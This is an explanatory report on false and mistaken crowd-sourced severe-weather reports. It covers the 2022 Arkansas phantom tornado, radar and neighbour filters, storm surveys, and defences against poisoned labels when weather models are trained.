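Researchers also use plausibility checks to clean training data. In *Winter Precipitation Type Diagnosis and Uncertainty Quantification*, Becker, Gagne and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on mPING reports to distinguish rain, snow, freezing rain and ice pellets. Trained on unfiltered reports, the network gave substantial probabilities of frozen precipitation even when the surface was well above freezing. Forecasters said such output would make them distrust the model.

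The researchers then removed reports that conflicted with the wet-bulb temperature, the temperature that air would reach if water evaporated into it until it was saturated. They rejected reports of snow where the surface wet-bulb temperature was above 3°C, rain where it was below −1°C, and freezing rain where it was above 0°C. For freezing rain and ice pellets, they also required the temperature to cross the freezing point at least twice between the ground and the upper air, because both normally form when snow melts in a warm layer and then falls into cold air.

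These rules and the decision to use only data from October to May reduced the dataset from about 2.55 million examples to 1.5 million. The published totals don't separate the two effects.

This is unusually direct evidence that bad crowd-sourced reports can change what a weather model learns, but it does not show that hoaxers caused the problem. Becker and colleagues mention deliberate false reports, including ones that might support insurance fraud, but they also list ignorance, mismatched times and places, and errors in the weather data. Some users may have reported summer hail as ice pellets. "Sleet" means ice pellets in North America but a mixture of rain and snow in some other parts of the world.

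### When a liar picks the right storm

An invented example shows how much a report adds to the radar evidence. Suppose hail falls from 60% of storms with a strong radar signature and from 2% of those with a weak one. Suppose also that somebody reports hail 50% of the time when it falls and 5% of the time when it doesn't.

| 1,000 storms of each kind | Reported, with hail | Reported, without hail | Share of reports that are true |
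|---|---|---|---|
| Strong signature | 300 | 20 | 94% |
| Weak signature | 10 | 49 | 17% |
| Strong signature, targeted by a liar | 300 | 200 | 60% |

The same report is very convincing in a strong storm and probably wrong in a weak one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence, explains why:

odds of hail after a report = odds before × (chance of a report if there is hail ÷ chance of a report if there is none)

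The fraction is 50% ÷ 5%, or 10, in both kinds of storm. In a strong storm the odds rise from 1.5 to 15, which is a probability of 94%. In a weak storm they rise from about 0.02 to 0.2, which is a probability of 17%.

In the last row, a liar chooses strong storms, and half of those without hail get a false report. The fraction becomes 50% ÷ 50%, or 1, so the report doesn't change the odds. Its probability of being true is 60%, the same as the forecaster's estimate from radar alone. A radar check would accept all 500 reports.

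Smaller numbers of false reports would do partial damage. If false reports followed 20% of the hail-free strong storms, 79% of reports would be true. Reaching that level across a whole country would take far more false reports than any known hoaxer has sent, but one person could reach it for a single county's storms.

The sender in 2007 and the woman in Ohio both placed false reports inside real storms. The Swiss app makes this easy, because the hail button is on the same page as the live radar map. This layout is convenient for honest users, and a hoaxer could find the same map elsewhere.

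### Checking a report against its neighbours

A second report helps where the radar evidence is doubtful. In the weak storms above, the probability of hail is 17% with one report, 67% with two and 95% with three. This works only if the reports are independent, since three reports from one person with three phones provide no more evidence than one.

Kopp and colleagues built a filter on this principle. It links any two reports that are close in both distance and time, and keeps a group of linked reports only if it contains at least five. They tried limits of 8 kilometres and 8 minutes, 12 kilometres and 12 minutes, and 16 kilometres and 16 minutes, which all suit a storm moving at 60 kilometres an hour.

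Depending on the limits, the neighbour filter and the radar filter agreed on 87% to 96% of reports. On 20 June 2021, when severe hailstorms crossed northern Switzerland, users sent 4,164 reports. With the middle setting, the two filters treated them as follows:

| | Radar filter kept | Radar filter removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Neighbour filter kept** | 3,321 | 124 |
| **Neighbour filter removed** | 162 | 557 |

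The 124 reports that only the neighbour filter kept were probably false or mistaken, since hail is unlikely without a 35 dBZ echo. Most probably passed the filter because they happened to be grouped with honest reports. A hoaxer could get a false report through deliberately by adding it to a large group of real ones.

Faking a whole group of reports is harder, because the researchers removed anyone who sent more than four reports in a day, so a single user ID could not supply the necessary five. Two phones could, with three reports from one and two from the other. Barras and colleagues had already found clusters of implausible reports in populated areas where the radar showed no suitable storm.

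Checking a report against its neighbours also requires enough reports nearby. Of the reports that passed the earlier Swiss filters, 86% were the only one in their square kilometre and five-minute interval. Kopp and colleagues could use much wider limits because 56% of the Swiss population had the app, and they restricted their study to densely populated areas, daylight hours and summer. Kempf considered a similar check for Germany but warned that only cities usually have enough reports. A hail report from a remote valley would fail such a check, although Barras and colleagues found many of these reports plausible, and independent reports confirmed some of them.

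The US Geological Survey combines earthquake reports within blocks 1 or 10 kilometres wide. Its FAQ page, *Did You Feel It?*, describes several responses from one area as "our best filter" against people who exaggerate for fun. It adds that the crowd's combined reports usually outweigh individual eccentricities, "but not always".

One exception is that a person can have more influence on the calculated intensity than in a simple average, because the agency combines the answers to each question separately and leaves out people who skipped that question. If nobody else in a block answered the question about pictures on the wall, one person's claim that the pictures moved changes that part of the score from 0 to 1 for the whole block.

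Neighbouring reports can disagree and still both be correct. Elmore examined mPING reports that disagreed with nearby reports of freezing rain. If people had mistaken ordinary rain for freezing rain, most of the disagreeing reports should have been of rain. Only 17% were, while 60% were of ice pellets. He concluded that the observers were most likely correct, because freezing rain can change to ice pellets over a short distance.

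Becker and colleagues used a majority vote when several mPING reports fell in the same hour and 13-kilometre square. They settled ties in favour of the more hazardous type, ranking freezing rain as the most hazardous. This is a cautious choice when reports are honest, but it would let one false report of freezing rain override one true report of rain. They applied the temperature filter after the vote, so if it rejected the false report, the square would have no label.

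Private weather stations allow a stricter comparison because they report continuously. *Enhancing the Accuracy of Spatio-Temporal Models for Wind Speed Prediction* (2025) describes a test in Ireland that kept a private station only if its wind readings had a rank correlation above 0.5 with those of at least five of its nearest neighbours. A rank correlation measures how consistently two sets of readings rise and fall together, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. After this and other checks, 26 private stations remained alongside 23 official ones.

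The test removes a station whose readings make no sense, but it can miss brief tampering. A false spike lasting half an hour, like those at Charles de Gaulle airport, would hardly change a correlation calculated over months. An anemometer that always reads 30% too low would also pass, so researchers usually correct for such bias separately.

### True reports that the filters discard

In the invented example, a forecaster who rejected every report from a weak storm would remove 49 false reports and 10 true ones. Those 10 are the only record of hail that the radar barely detected. A model trained on the remaining reports would learn that weak storms never produce hail, so people under them would get no warning.

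Kempf found that the German checks for hail, lightning and wind were too strict and had flagged many reports that might have been useful. Part of the problem with wind was the app's menu, which at first let people report wind only by the damage it caused. Users who wanted to report a strong wind without damage chose a damage category anyway, and the check rejected their reports because the forecast wind was too weak to cause damage. The service replaced the menu with a scale of wind strength.

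Temperature filters can also reject true reports when the temperature data are wrong. Becker and colleagues cite research showing that estimates of temperature near the ground can be off by 4°C or more, while a change of less than half a degree in the lowest air can change the type of precipitation. During a storm at Christmas 2023, an airport station in Aberdeen, South Dakota, recorded freezing rain for hours while the air was slightly above freezing, at times by about 1°C. Humidity would determine whether a similar mPING report passed the filter, because drier air has a lower wet-bulb temperature at the same air temperature.

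Filters remove honest reports mainly in borderline weather, where false labels also do the most damage to the model. A stricter filter therefore protects the model from those labels but also removes many of the honest reports that are most useful to it.

### Testing a radar model on reports filtered by radar

A radar filter can also inflate the hit rate of a radar-based model when researchers test the model against the surviving reports. Suppose 100 hailstorms produce reports and the model detects 80 of them, a hit rate of 80%. If a filter based on the same radar first deletes the reports from the other 20 storms, the measured hit rate rises to 100%.

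Barras and colleagues tried to limit this effect by setting their filter at 35 dBZ, below the 45 dBZ minimum that MeteoSwiss's probability-of-hail product requires. In the earlier version of the app's data, 54% of the reports that passed the filter had a signal from the product nearby. Among those without a signal, 43% had no nearby echo as strong as 45 dBZ. A 45 dBZ filter over the same distance and time would have deleted these reports, about 3,300 in all, and raised the share with a signal to about 67% without any change to the product. Some of them were probably jokes or sleet, but others may have been real hail that the product missed.

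Becker and colleagues' model has a similar problem, because the test reports passed through the same temperature filter as the training reports. The model's inputs include the temperature and humidity that the researchers used to calculate the wet-bulb temperature. It can therefore learn the filter's limits, and the test includes no reports of snow at 4°C that would prove it wrong. The comparison with older methods is more reliable than the scores, since those methods also depend on temperature. The researchers added two case studies that used airport stations instead of mPING, but those stations' instruments can't identify ice pellets.

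The neighbour filter avoids this problem because it uses only the reports. Kopp and colleagues tested the Swiss radar products with the neighbour filter alone, then added the radar filter. With the strictest neighbour limits, adding it hardly changed the scores. In Swiss cities in summer, the radar filter therefore seems to have added little bias when used after the neighbour filter. The test doesn't show whether the same is true in the countryside, where too few people report for a neighbour filter to work and researchers are most likely to need the radar.

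Automatic hail sensors would provide a check on crowd-sourced reports that is independent of both pranksters and radar. MeteoSwiss planned a network of 80 sensors, each of which records the impact of individual hailstones on a disc. Each sensor measures hail only at its own location, so the network can check a sample of storms but not every report.

False reports could also affect a model that has never used them directly. Kopp and colleagues used filtered reports to propose a new calibration of the probability-of-hail product, and other researchers have used that product as the label for a deep-learning model of thunderstorms. If MeteoSwiss adopted the new calibration, any false reports that passed the filters would slightly influence the radar estimates and the models trained on those estimates. A few false reports would make no practical difference, because the calibration dataset contained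 more than 100,000 reports before filtering.

Researchers can measure how much a filter affects their results if the rejected reports still exist. The USGS never edits the original responses and only flags those it suspects. Kempf recommends recording which version of the checks applied to each report, because a service may change its thresholds several times. With the rejected reports and the reasons for rejecting them, a researcher could train and score the same model under a strict filter and a loose one, and see which conclusions depend on the filter.

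## How do people check reports before they enter the permanent record?

Automatic filters compare a report with existing data. People can also collect new evidence by phoning a witness or driving out to look at the damage. In the United States, the local forecast office does most of this work. A forecaster judges the report during the storm, colleagues may investigate over the next few days, and a senior meteorologist certifies the entry in Storm Data, the permanent record, about two months later.

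One storm in 2022 went through all of these stages. On 15 April, four days after the false reports from Ohio, the Little Rock office declared a tornado emergency in north-eastern Arkansas. The next day a survey team found no evidence of a tornado.

### During the storm

The ordinary tornado warnings on 15 April were reasonable under the "two out of three" rule that forecasters near Milwaukee followed in 2007, according to Claims Journal, because both the radar and a spotter indicated a tornado. The National Weather Service says the radar detected strong rotation. A spotter reported a large tornado near the town of Hardy just after 7 p.m., according to FOX Weather's *Softball-sized hail reported in Arkansas on Friday* (2022).

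At 7:18 p.m. the National Weather Service office reported a "confirmed large and extremely dangerous tornado" near Cherokee Village. Its *Severe Weather Statement* (2022) cites emergency managers as the source but does not explain how they confirmed the tornado. At 7:45 p.m. the office's *Tornado Warning* (2022) declared an emergency for Imboden, Black Rock and Walnut Ridge.

A tornado emergency has stricter conditions than a tornado warning. *Phantom tornado* (Navarro, 2022) lists three: a severe threat to life, catastrophic damage that is happening or about to happen, and a tornado that someone has seen or that radar confirms. On 15 April, forecasters judged all three mainly from reports from the ground, so these were not independent tests. People reported funnels and wrecked property, and forecasters assumed that the funnels had caused the damage.

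Reed Timmer, a meteorologist who was reporting live that night, told Navarro that the storm was on the cool side of a warm front, where a destructive tornado was highly unlikely. Smith argued in *Investigative Report* (2022), a blog post he wrote the next day, that the radar also gave some grounds for doubt. He measured average rotating winds of 54 miles per hour just before the 7:45 emergency, compared with 102 for a strong tornado in Texas three days earlier, and saw no sign of debris in the air.

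Smith's comparison is less conclusive than it looks. Timmer said the storm was in a "radar hole", so far from the nearest radar that the beam passed over the lowest part of the storm, and a tornado there might not have shown up clearly. Forecasters depend most on spotters in places like this, where they are also least able to check spotters' reports.

### The damage survey

National Weather Service offices don't survey the damage from every storm. Under the agency's instructions, a survey is "desirable" when one of the office's two senior meteorologists thinks the record needs more information, and staff should go before clean-up crews remove the evidence. According to *The Art of Surveying Tornado and Straight Line Wind Damage* (Palmer, 2023), staff decide where to look by starting from the warnings and damage reports and drawing search areas around the tracks of rotation on radar.

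The main task is to tell a tornado's damage from that of straight-line winds, which rush out of a thunderstorm and push most things the same way. Staff can attribute the damage to a tornado if nothing else could have caused it, or if they find two of these four signs:

- The damage path has clear edges.
- Something blew across the path, for example leaving trees at an angle of 30 degrees or more to it.
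- There are traces of smaller whirlwinds inside the tornado, grooves in the ground, or debris that hit with extreme force.
- The debris lies in a pattern that suggests winds blowing inwards.

The Little Rock team examined damage in Fulton, Sharp and Lawrence counties and attributed it to straight-line winds and large, wind-blown hail, according to KTLO's *National Weather Service unable to confirm tornado from Friday storms* (2022). This is strong evidence against a large tornado, which would almost certainly have left a recognisable path, but weaker evidence against a brief one over open fields.

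A tornado can also enter the record without having caused any damage. The instructions let staff record one based on eyewitness accounts, photographs or videos from "credible sources" that show a violent circulation reaching from the cloud to the ground. On 15 April there were both eyewitnesses and videos, but the office decided that no tornado had occurred. It was probably right, but the decision depended on staff recognising that the videos were misleading. The instructions date from July 2021, before anyone could generate realistic tornado imagery in seconds, and their tornado criteria don't define "credible".

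### Mistaken or malicious?

Because the survey had found no tornado, the weather service investigated whether people had lied. An official told FOX Weather that staff would review how the reports had arrived and who had sent them (*‘Informal review’ to be conducted after flurry of Tornado Warnings*). A spokeswoman told Navarro that the investigation also covered the 11 April emergency. The agency does not appear to have published a conclusion.

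On the available evidence, the report was probably an honest mistake. John Wetter, the president of Spotter Network, said that only one report had come through the network during the storm and that its sender had meant well. Jesse Ferrell, an AccuWeather meteorologist, thought the videos showed a harmless "tube cloud" that only a very experienced spotter would have recognised. After dark, with only lightning to see by, even an experienced spotter might have reported it as a precaution.

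The damage was misleading too. Hail of 4 inches or more had broken windshields and damaged homes, and people also reported flipped cars on a highway at Walnut Ridge. Officials later said straight-line winds had flipped the cars, while Ferrell attributed it to a traffic accident on a road slick with hail. Anyone who had seen the cloud and heard about the cars could easily have concluded that there was a tornado.

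Smith suspected a deliberate hoax. His best evidence was a photograph from a tornado outbreak the previous December, which somebody had lightened and posted as a picture of northern Arkansas while the storm was in progress. This looks like deliberate deception. Wetter had said that there had been no "fake" reports, but he could vouch only for his own network. Still, nothing shows that forecasters relied on the photograph, and they already had the emergency managers' report.

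Spotter Network banned entering positions by hand on 21 April, but the ban would not have helped on 15 April. Its training and reviews can teach spotters to describe clouds more carefully but are unlikely to prepare most of them for a case that Ferrell thought would fool nearly everyone.

### What stayed in the record

The National Weather Service's *Storm Data and Unusual Weather Phenomena* (2022), the Little Rock office's final entries for April, has a print date of 1 July. It lists no tornado for 15 April. It keeps five hail reports and one wind report from the emergency storm. The wind report, of a destroyed shop building, came from social media.

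The tornado the Ohio woman invented near Jacksonville and Cabot is also absent. That is reassuring, but the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette described only one of her five false reports about the state. Any of the other four could have become an ordinary-looking hail or wind entry.

The same document shows how reports from mPING, an anonymous app, reach the permanent record. At least eight of the month's entries mention the app, six of them for hail. Staff corrected the time of one report, so somebody had evidently compared it with other information. Two of the hail entries, six minutes apart, give the same location and the same size, 1.5 inches, and may well have come from one person.

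Five of those six hail entries list their source as "Mesonet", which normally means a network of automatic weather stations, and the sixth lists "Public". A researcher who tried to remove anonymous reports by dropping "Public" and "Social Media" would therefore keep the five "Mesonet" entries, and might give them extra weight as instrument readings. The office's printout does include the sources, which the published version is supposed to omit.

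Nationally, there are usually fewer tornadoes in the final record than in the preliminary reports. Carlson, Brooks and colleagues, in *Comparing Historic Preliminary SPC Tornado Storm Reports to the Final Number*, compared the two for each day from 2012 to 2024 and fitted a line:

final tornadoes = 0.65 × preliminary reports + 1.29

On a day with 20 reports, the formula gives about 14 tornadoes. Several people often report the same tornado as it crosses the countryside, so the other six reports are not necessarily false. On 27 April 2011, one of the worst tornado days in US history, the weather service received 292 preliminary reports and eventually confirmed 173 tornadoes.

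Review can also add tornadoes to the record. On 15 December 2021 there were 72 preliminary reports and 125 confirmed tornadoes. The researchers suggest that survey teams found tornado damage where people had first assumed straight-line winds.

The study can't be used to estimate how many reports are false because it left out every day that had reports but no confirmed tornado, when all the reports were wrong. Some forecasters publish a local storm report at once, while others wait until the survey is complete, so a "preliminary" report from one office may have been checked more than one from another.

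### Hail, wind and missing evidence

Surveys protect the tornado record much better than the hail record. In the Little Rock office's file for April 2022, five entries list a survey as their source, and all five are for tornadoes. None of the more than 60 hail entries lists a survey, and neither do any of the wind entries.

Hail often melts before anyone can drive out to check it. Large stones leave dents and broken glass, but a report of 1-inch hail on grass may leave nothing to examine by the next morning. The National Weather Service tells offices to enter all reports of hail of three-quarters of an inch or more, so the nickel-sized hail that the 2007 hoaxer invented would still qualify. In practice, a report is likely to stay in the record unless someone has a reason to doubt it.

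The instructions call for more caution when staff infer weather from damage. Staff should not treat a single fallen rotten tree as proof of a 50-knot gust, and should be "very careful" about using damaged crops as evidence of 1-inch hail, because smaller stones can ruin a crop. They should check such claims by phoning someone who lives nearby or by looking at other reports from the area. This is sensible protection against exaggerated insurance claims, provided that the person they phone isn't the claimant.

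Wind over open country leaves little evidence, so a survey team can't confirm a real gust that hit nothing or disprove an invented one. For the same reason, Palmer reminds staff that a lack of damage reports does not mean there was no tornado.

Offices have to keep the documents behind their entries for only two years. After that, a researcher who doubts a report may have only the entry to check.

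### Have staffing cuts reduced surveys?

The National Weather Service lost many employees in 2025. That spring, 55 of its 122 forecast offices had at least 20% of their posts vacant, which experts called critical understaffing, according to PBS News' *Nearly half of National Weather Service offices are critically understaffed, experts warn*. The office in Louisville, Kentucky, could not survey tornado damage one Thursday, during a week when the agency logged at least 75 preliminary tornado reports.

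Staff shortages only partly explained the delay. In a statement quoted in The Independent's *Tornado damage is taking longer to confirm in some areas*, the office also blamed the continuing threat of storms and floods, and said it expected to send teams out towards the end of the weekend. Even a fully staffed office might have waited in such weather.

A delay of a few days still matters, because residents start clearing fallen trees straight away. But the Louisville case is evidence only of late surveys at one office in one very busy week. Showing that the cuts reduced surveys nationally would require comparing the number of surveys before and after 2025 and allowing for differences in the weather, and no such comparison appears to exist. If surveys did become rarer, the most likely effects would be that more weak tornadoes are missed and more doubtful reports stay in the record.

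### Europe's graded reports

Storm Data doesn't grade its entries by quality, so one that a survey team confirmed can look much like one that nobody checked. The European Severe Weather Database (ESWD), which the European Severe Storms Laboratory runs, gives each report a quality level. The laboratory's *ESWD Quality control* (2019) sets out who can assign each level.

| Level | Meaning | Who can raise a report to this level |
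|---|---|---|
| QC0 | As received, for example from the public | No check yet |
| QC0+ | Passed a plausibility check | The laboratory's staff, within a few days |
| QC1 | Confirmed by a reliable source | The laboratory, a national weather service or a volunteer observer network |
| QC2 | Subject of a scientific case study | The laboratory or a national weather service |

The plausibility check removes "easily detectable rubbish", according to the European Severe Storms Laboratory's *ESWD Quality Control* page. The laboratory suggests using reports of QC1 or better for statistical studies, and allows QC0+ for some purposes with caution. The laboratory's *ESWD data format specification* (2026) still includes these levels.

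Quality levels are more useful to a modeller than a yes-or-no record, because the modeller can include weaker reports when many examples are needed and exclude them when reliability matters more. But a QC1 report can still be wrong. The laboratory's list of reliable sources includes certified storm spotters, so a spotter who mistook a tube cloud for a tornado could produce a "confirmed" report. The list also includes conclusive photographs and videos with an accurate time and place, so whoever assigns the level now has to rule out generated images as well as old ones.

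Training a model only on the better reports can also bias it. The European Severe Storms Laboratory's *ESWD User Guide* warns that reporting rates vary by place and over time. Because volunteer networks can confirm reports, a model trained only on confirmed (QC1) reports might predict more hail in regions with an active network.

### Trust after a hoax

Dennis Cavanaugh's office in Little Rock found Spotter Network harder to trust after the hoax of 11 April, but the hoax hardly justifies a large change. The five false reports equalled less than 0.2% of those that members had sent in 2021, so a forecaster who started ignoring the network would lose hundreds of true reports for every false one avoided.

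Forecasters may still be right to ask for more confirmation of some reports than others, because a false report of a large tornado heading for a town can change what thousands of people do, while a false report of small hail changes little. It makes sense to ask for a second source before declaring an emergency and to accept a single report for an ordinary warning. However, a rule like this would have failed on 15 April, because forecasters had several sources and all of them were wrong.

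Broadcasters and the public can also lose trust. During the false reports of 2007, the chief meteorologist at WAND-TV in Illinois noticed that the official warnings didn't seem to match his own radar. Smith feared that people in northern Arkansas would be less likely to take shelter the next time. That is plausible, though he offered no evidence that it happened.

Cavanaugh's remedy is to recruit more honest spotters, and a rough calculation shows why it could work. Suppose each spotter near a storm has a 30% chance of a clear view of the place where a hoaxer has reported a tornado. The chance that at least one spotter can contradict the hoaxer is 30% with one spotter, 83% with five, and 97% with ten.

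This calculation relies on knowing which spotters saw nothing, but spotters normally report only what they see, so forecasters would have to ask them. It also assumes that spotters make independent mistakes. On 15 April many honest people were looking at the same deceptive cloud, and more spotters might only have produced more reports of a tornado. Extra spotters are therefore a better defence against a liar in another state than against a cloud that looks like a tornado.

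### Which version do models learn from?

Researchers use both the preliminary and the final record. Flora and colleagues used preliminary local storm reports in 2020 and the final record, Storm Data, in 2026. Becker and colleagues used mPING reports that no forecast office had reviewed.

For tornadoes, the final version is clearly better. If the spotter's report from Hardy became a local storm report, a model trained on preliminary data would have the storm of 15 April labeled as producing a tornado, while one trained on Storm Data would have it labeled correctly as producing none. The drawback is that the final entries were not ready for weeks.

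The choice matters much less for hail, because few hail reports get another check between the two versions. The largest hailstone in the final record for 15 April was 4.25 inches across, near Cherokee Village, and the listed source was "Broadcast Media".

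## Can a model be trained safely on reports that may be false?

A researcher training a hail model on Storm Data must decide how much to trust an entry like the 4.25-inch hailstone near Cherokee Village. The report is probably genuine, since large hail broke windshields in that storm, but an undetected false report would look much the same. Several methods limit how much a false report can change a model, mostly by reducing the influence of unusual reports or unproven sources. With rare hazards, this can also remove real events.

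### Learning whom to trust

One option is truth discovery. The CRH method that Fang and colleagues attacked starts by weighting all reporters equally. It then alternates between estimating the events and reweighting the reporters by their errors until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose three honest spotters and a liar report hail from the same two storms. The honest spotters report 2.0, 2.5 and 2.0 cm for the first storm and 3.0, 3.0 and 3.5 cm for the second. The liar reports 5.5 and 6.5 cm.

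| Round | Storm 1 (cm) | Storm 2 (cm) | Honest spotters' weights | Liar's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.1, 2.6, 2.6 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.7, 5.1, 5.1 | 0.02 |

By the third round the liar has almost no influence, and the estimates match the averages of the honest reports.

For yes-or-no reports, the classic method is the Dawid–Skene model, published in 1979. It estimates how often each observer reports hail when it falls and how often they report it when it doesn't. The method uses these rates to estimate the probability of hail in each storm, uses the probabilities to improve the rates, and repeats. Suppose hail falls from 30% of storms of a certain kind, and an observer reports 80% of real hail but also reports hail in 5% of hail-free storms. A report from that observer raises the probability of hail to 87%, while a report from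 someone who claims hail in every storm leaves it at 30%.

The Dawid–Skene model also needs data on who saw no hail, which storm reports rarely include. A person who sent no report may have watched the sky and seen no hail, or may have been asleep.

### How liars earn trust

Fang and colleagues point out that most truth-discovery methods assume errors are accidental. If the liar in the example runs four accounts that all send the same false sizes, the plain average for the first storm is 4.1 cm. Truth discovery does worse. The four accounts are closest to that average, so they gain weight in each round until the estimate settles at about 5.0 cm. In Fang and colleagues' attacks, the fake workers stayed within the range of the honest answers for each item, so a check for extreme values would not have caught them.

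A single account can distort an estimate if it builds a good record first. Suppose three honest spotters are each off by 0.5 cm in 20 storms, while a fourth copies the consensus and is off by 0.1 cm. The CRH formula gives the fourth about four times the weight of each honest spotter. If the fourth then reports 6 cm when the others report 2 cm, the estimate is 4.3 cm, compared with 3.0 cm for a plain average.

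A researcher who recalculates the weights after the new storm, with that storm included, gets about 2.6 cm, because the false report now lowers the liar's weight. A forecaster using the old weights during the storm would not have this advantage. Recalculating also helps less when the liar has a longer record of accurate reports. After 200 of them, the estimate would still be about 4.0 cm.

Few people see 200 hailstorms, but a liar could build a record with accurate reports of ordinary rain if the system keeps one weight for all types of weather. No hoaxer is known to have done this, and separate weights for each hazard would prevent it.

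How much trust a newcomer gets depends on the method. In the Gaussian Truth Model, it depends on how widely a reporter's answers scatter:

scatter = (2β + total squared error) ÷ (2(α + 1) + number of reports)

The designer chooses α and β, which set the scatter for someone with no history. With α = 4 and β = 5, a newcomer starts with a scatter of 1. Someone with 100 reports and a total squared error of 1 has a scatter of 0.1, so they have ten times the influence of a newcomer.

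These weights matter most when several people report the same event. If only one person reports a storm, the CRH estimate is that person's answer, even if their record is poor. The Gaussian Truth Model would pull the estimate towards a typical value, but it would also shrink a true report of giant hail.

An anonymous app such as mPING provides no history of a user's past reports from which to judge their reliability. Even random device IDs, like those the German app uses, provide little information about the many people who report only once.

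### Labels that carry a probability

A label doesn't have to be "yes" or "no". A soft label is a probability, such as 0.7 for a report that is 70% likely to be true. If q is the soft label and p is the model's prediction, the log loss becomes

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is smallest when p = q. For a group of similar storms, the model therefore learns the average of their soft labels.

In the earlier example of 1,000 similar storms, adding ten false hail reports to 20 true ones raised the learned probability from 2% to 3%. If the researcher can't tell which reports are false but knows that about a third of them are, labelling each reported storm 0.67 instead of 1 teaches the model the correct probability of 2%.

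This correction fails if the liar lies mostly about one kind of storm and the researcher discounts reports about every kind equally. The model will still predict too much hail from that kind of storm, and it will now predict too little from the others.

For wind, researchers could use the probabilities from Gallus and colleagues' model as soft labels for the many gusts estimated at 50 knots. But that model addresses exaggeration, so it could still assign a high probability to an invented gust if the weather could have produced one.

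### Changing the penalty for mistakes

A researcher can also choose a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels than the log loss. If the label is "yes", the log loss is 4.6 for a model that gave hail a 1% chance and 9.2 for a model that gave it a 0.01% chance. This penalty has no upper limit, so a single false report of hail under a clear sky can have a strong effect on a flexible model.

The absolute error is 1 − p for a "yes" label and p for a "no", so it never exceeds 1. It is a poor choice for rare hazards, though. For 1,000 similar storms with 20 "yes" labels, the total is

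20(1 − p) + 980p = 20 + 960p

which is smallest when p = 0. The model would avoid the false reports by never predicting hail at all.

The squared error also never exceeds 1, but it is smallest on average when p equals the share of "yes" labels, here 2%. It limits the effect of an absurd report and still lets the model learn about rare events. It does not protect against false reports that resemble true ones. If ten plausible false reports raise the number of "yes" labels to 30, both the squared error and the log loss lead to a prediction of 3%.

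### Why removing outliers can remove the hazard

Another defence is to measure how much each example influences the model and remove the most influential ones. Fang and colleagues did this with workers instead of examples, and it worked better than their other defence. For a rare hazard, however, the most influential examples are usually the real events, so this defence could remove them.

In the group of 1,000 storms with 20 hail reports, deleting a "no" label raises the learned probability from 2% to 2.002%. Deleting a "yes" label lowers it to 1.90%. Each hail report therefore has about 49 times as much influence as a storm without one. A rule that removed the most influential 2% of examples would delete all 20 hail reports.

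Removing the largest reported hailstones has a similar drawback, because it can delete the reports most useful to a model of damaging hail. It would do so for Arkansas on 15 April 2022, when hail larger than tennis balls fell. The rule might improve the Swiss app's data, where many reports of tennis-ball-sized hail were probably jokes.

It is safer to use influence to decide which reports someone should check. In *AI Product Security*, a guide for software developers, Isaac and Reno (2023) suggest looking at who sends the outliers. Outliers that keep coming from a few participants could indicate an attack, though Isaac and Reno warn that this test may not distinguish an attack from a natural change in the data. A severe hailstorm over one small town, for example, would also produce extreme reports from a few people.

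### Fifty models and a vote

Partitioned training limits how much of a system one false report can affect. The researcher splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and combines the models' predictions by vote.

Suppose 50 models vote on whether a storm will produce severe hail, and the result is 40 "no" and 10 "yes". Someone who corrupts one part can change at most one vote. If c models switch from "no" to "yes", "no" still wins as long as

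40 − c > 10 + c

which means that c must be less than 15. With 14 corrupted parts, the result is still 26 to 24. If each false report is confined to one part, 14 false reports cannot change the result, whatever they contain.

This is a mathematical guarantee, which the earlier methods don't offer, but it only ensures that the result is the same as it would have been without the false reports. That result could still be wrong. The protection also varies from storm to storm. A vote of 26 to 24 has no protection, because one switched vote produces a tie. Close votes are most likely in borderline storms, where false reports already do the most damage. The guarantee also fails if the models share anything learned from the reports, such as a common adjustment to their probabilities.

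For a rare hazard, the models should vote on whether the probability exceeds a useful threshold. A tornado model may almost never give a probability above 50%, so a vote on whether a tornado is more likely than not would nearly always be "no".

Random forests don't offer this guarantee, because each tree's sample normally comes from the whole dataset, and about 63% of the trees train on any given report.

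### Why the data should be split by reporter

The guarantee depends on how many parts of the data one person can corrupt. In the 2026 Warn-on-Forecast study, a single report could produce 200 or more labels. The table shows how many of 50 parts a hoaxer would corrupt on average under three ways of dividing the data.

| Data divided at random by | What the hoaxer sends | Parts corrupted |
|---|---|---|
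| Label | One report that produces 200 labels | 49 |
| Report | 25 reports | 20 |
| Reporter | Any number of reports from one account | 1 |

If a researcher had divided the data by report, the false reports that the 2007 hoaxer sent over one weekend would probably have been enough to overturn a 40-to-10 vote. Dividing the data by reporter would have confined them to one part, but only if the researcher could tell that they came from the same computer.

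Fifteen accounts in 15 different parts could still produce a tie, so this method also depends on making accounts hard to create. Researchers can't split mPING data by reporter, but they could split it by day, which would confine a weekend prank to one or two parts. But the 2026 study had 75 training days, so each of 50 models would learn from only one or two days of weather.

Severe events are so rare that splitting them can be very costly. The United States had 943 tornadoes in 2013. If each had one reporter, a year's data would divide as follows:

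| Models | Tornadoes per model | Corrupted parts a unanimous vote can withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 189 | 2 |
| 10 | 94 | 4 |
| 50 | 19 | 24 |

A model trained on 19 tornadoes will probably be poor. Weak models also disagree more often, which makes the votes closer and reduces the protection the extra models were meant to provide. Five or ten models would be more sensible for tornadoes, while a common hazard such as rain could support 50.

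Splitting by reporter can also create false "no" labels. If only one person reported a hailstorm, the other 49 parts contain no report of it, and a careless researcher would label it "no" in all of them. Each part should include a "no" example only if independent evidence, such as radar, suggests that no hail fell.

For crowd-sourced data, Isaac and Reno recommend the simpler precaution of choosing random subsets of a very large community. If a researcher used 10% of contributors, a hoaxer with one account would have a 90% chance of being left out. But the researcher would also lose about 90% of the severe reports, leaving too few to train most hazard models.

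### Keeping track of where labels came from

If someone discovers a hoax after training, the researcher needs to know which labels it affected. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) recommends three ordinary security measures: limiting who can change training data, monitoring the system, and keeping an audit trail that links data to the users who supplied it.

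Each label used to train a hazard model should include a link to the original report, a code for the sender, the time the report arrived, the version of the checks it passed, and whether it came from the preliminary or the final record. If Spotter Network later banned a member for false reporting, researchers could then find all the labels that relied on that person's reports. A label should stay "yes" if an honest report nearby also supports it.

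Reports are hard to trace in published US records because the final version of Storm Data omits their source. Random device codes would be enough to trace them, so real names aren't needed. Isaac and Reno advise keeping sensitive data out of logs and warn that detailed logs can take up a lot of storage.

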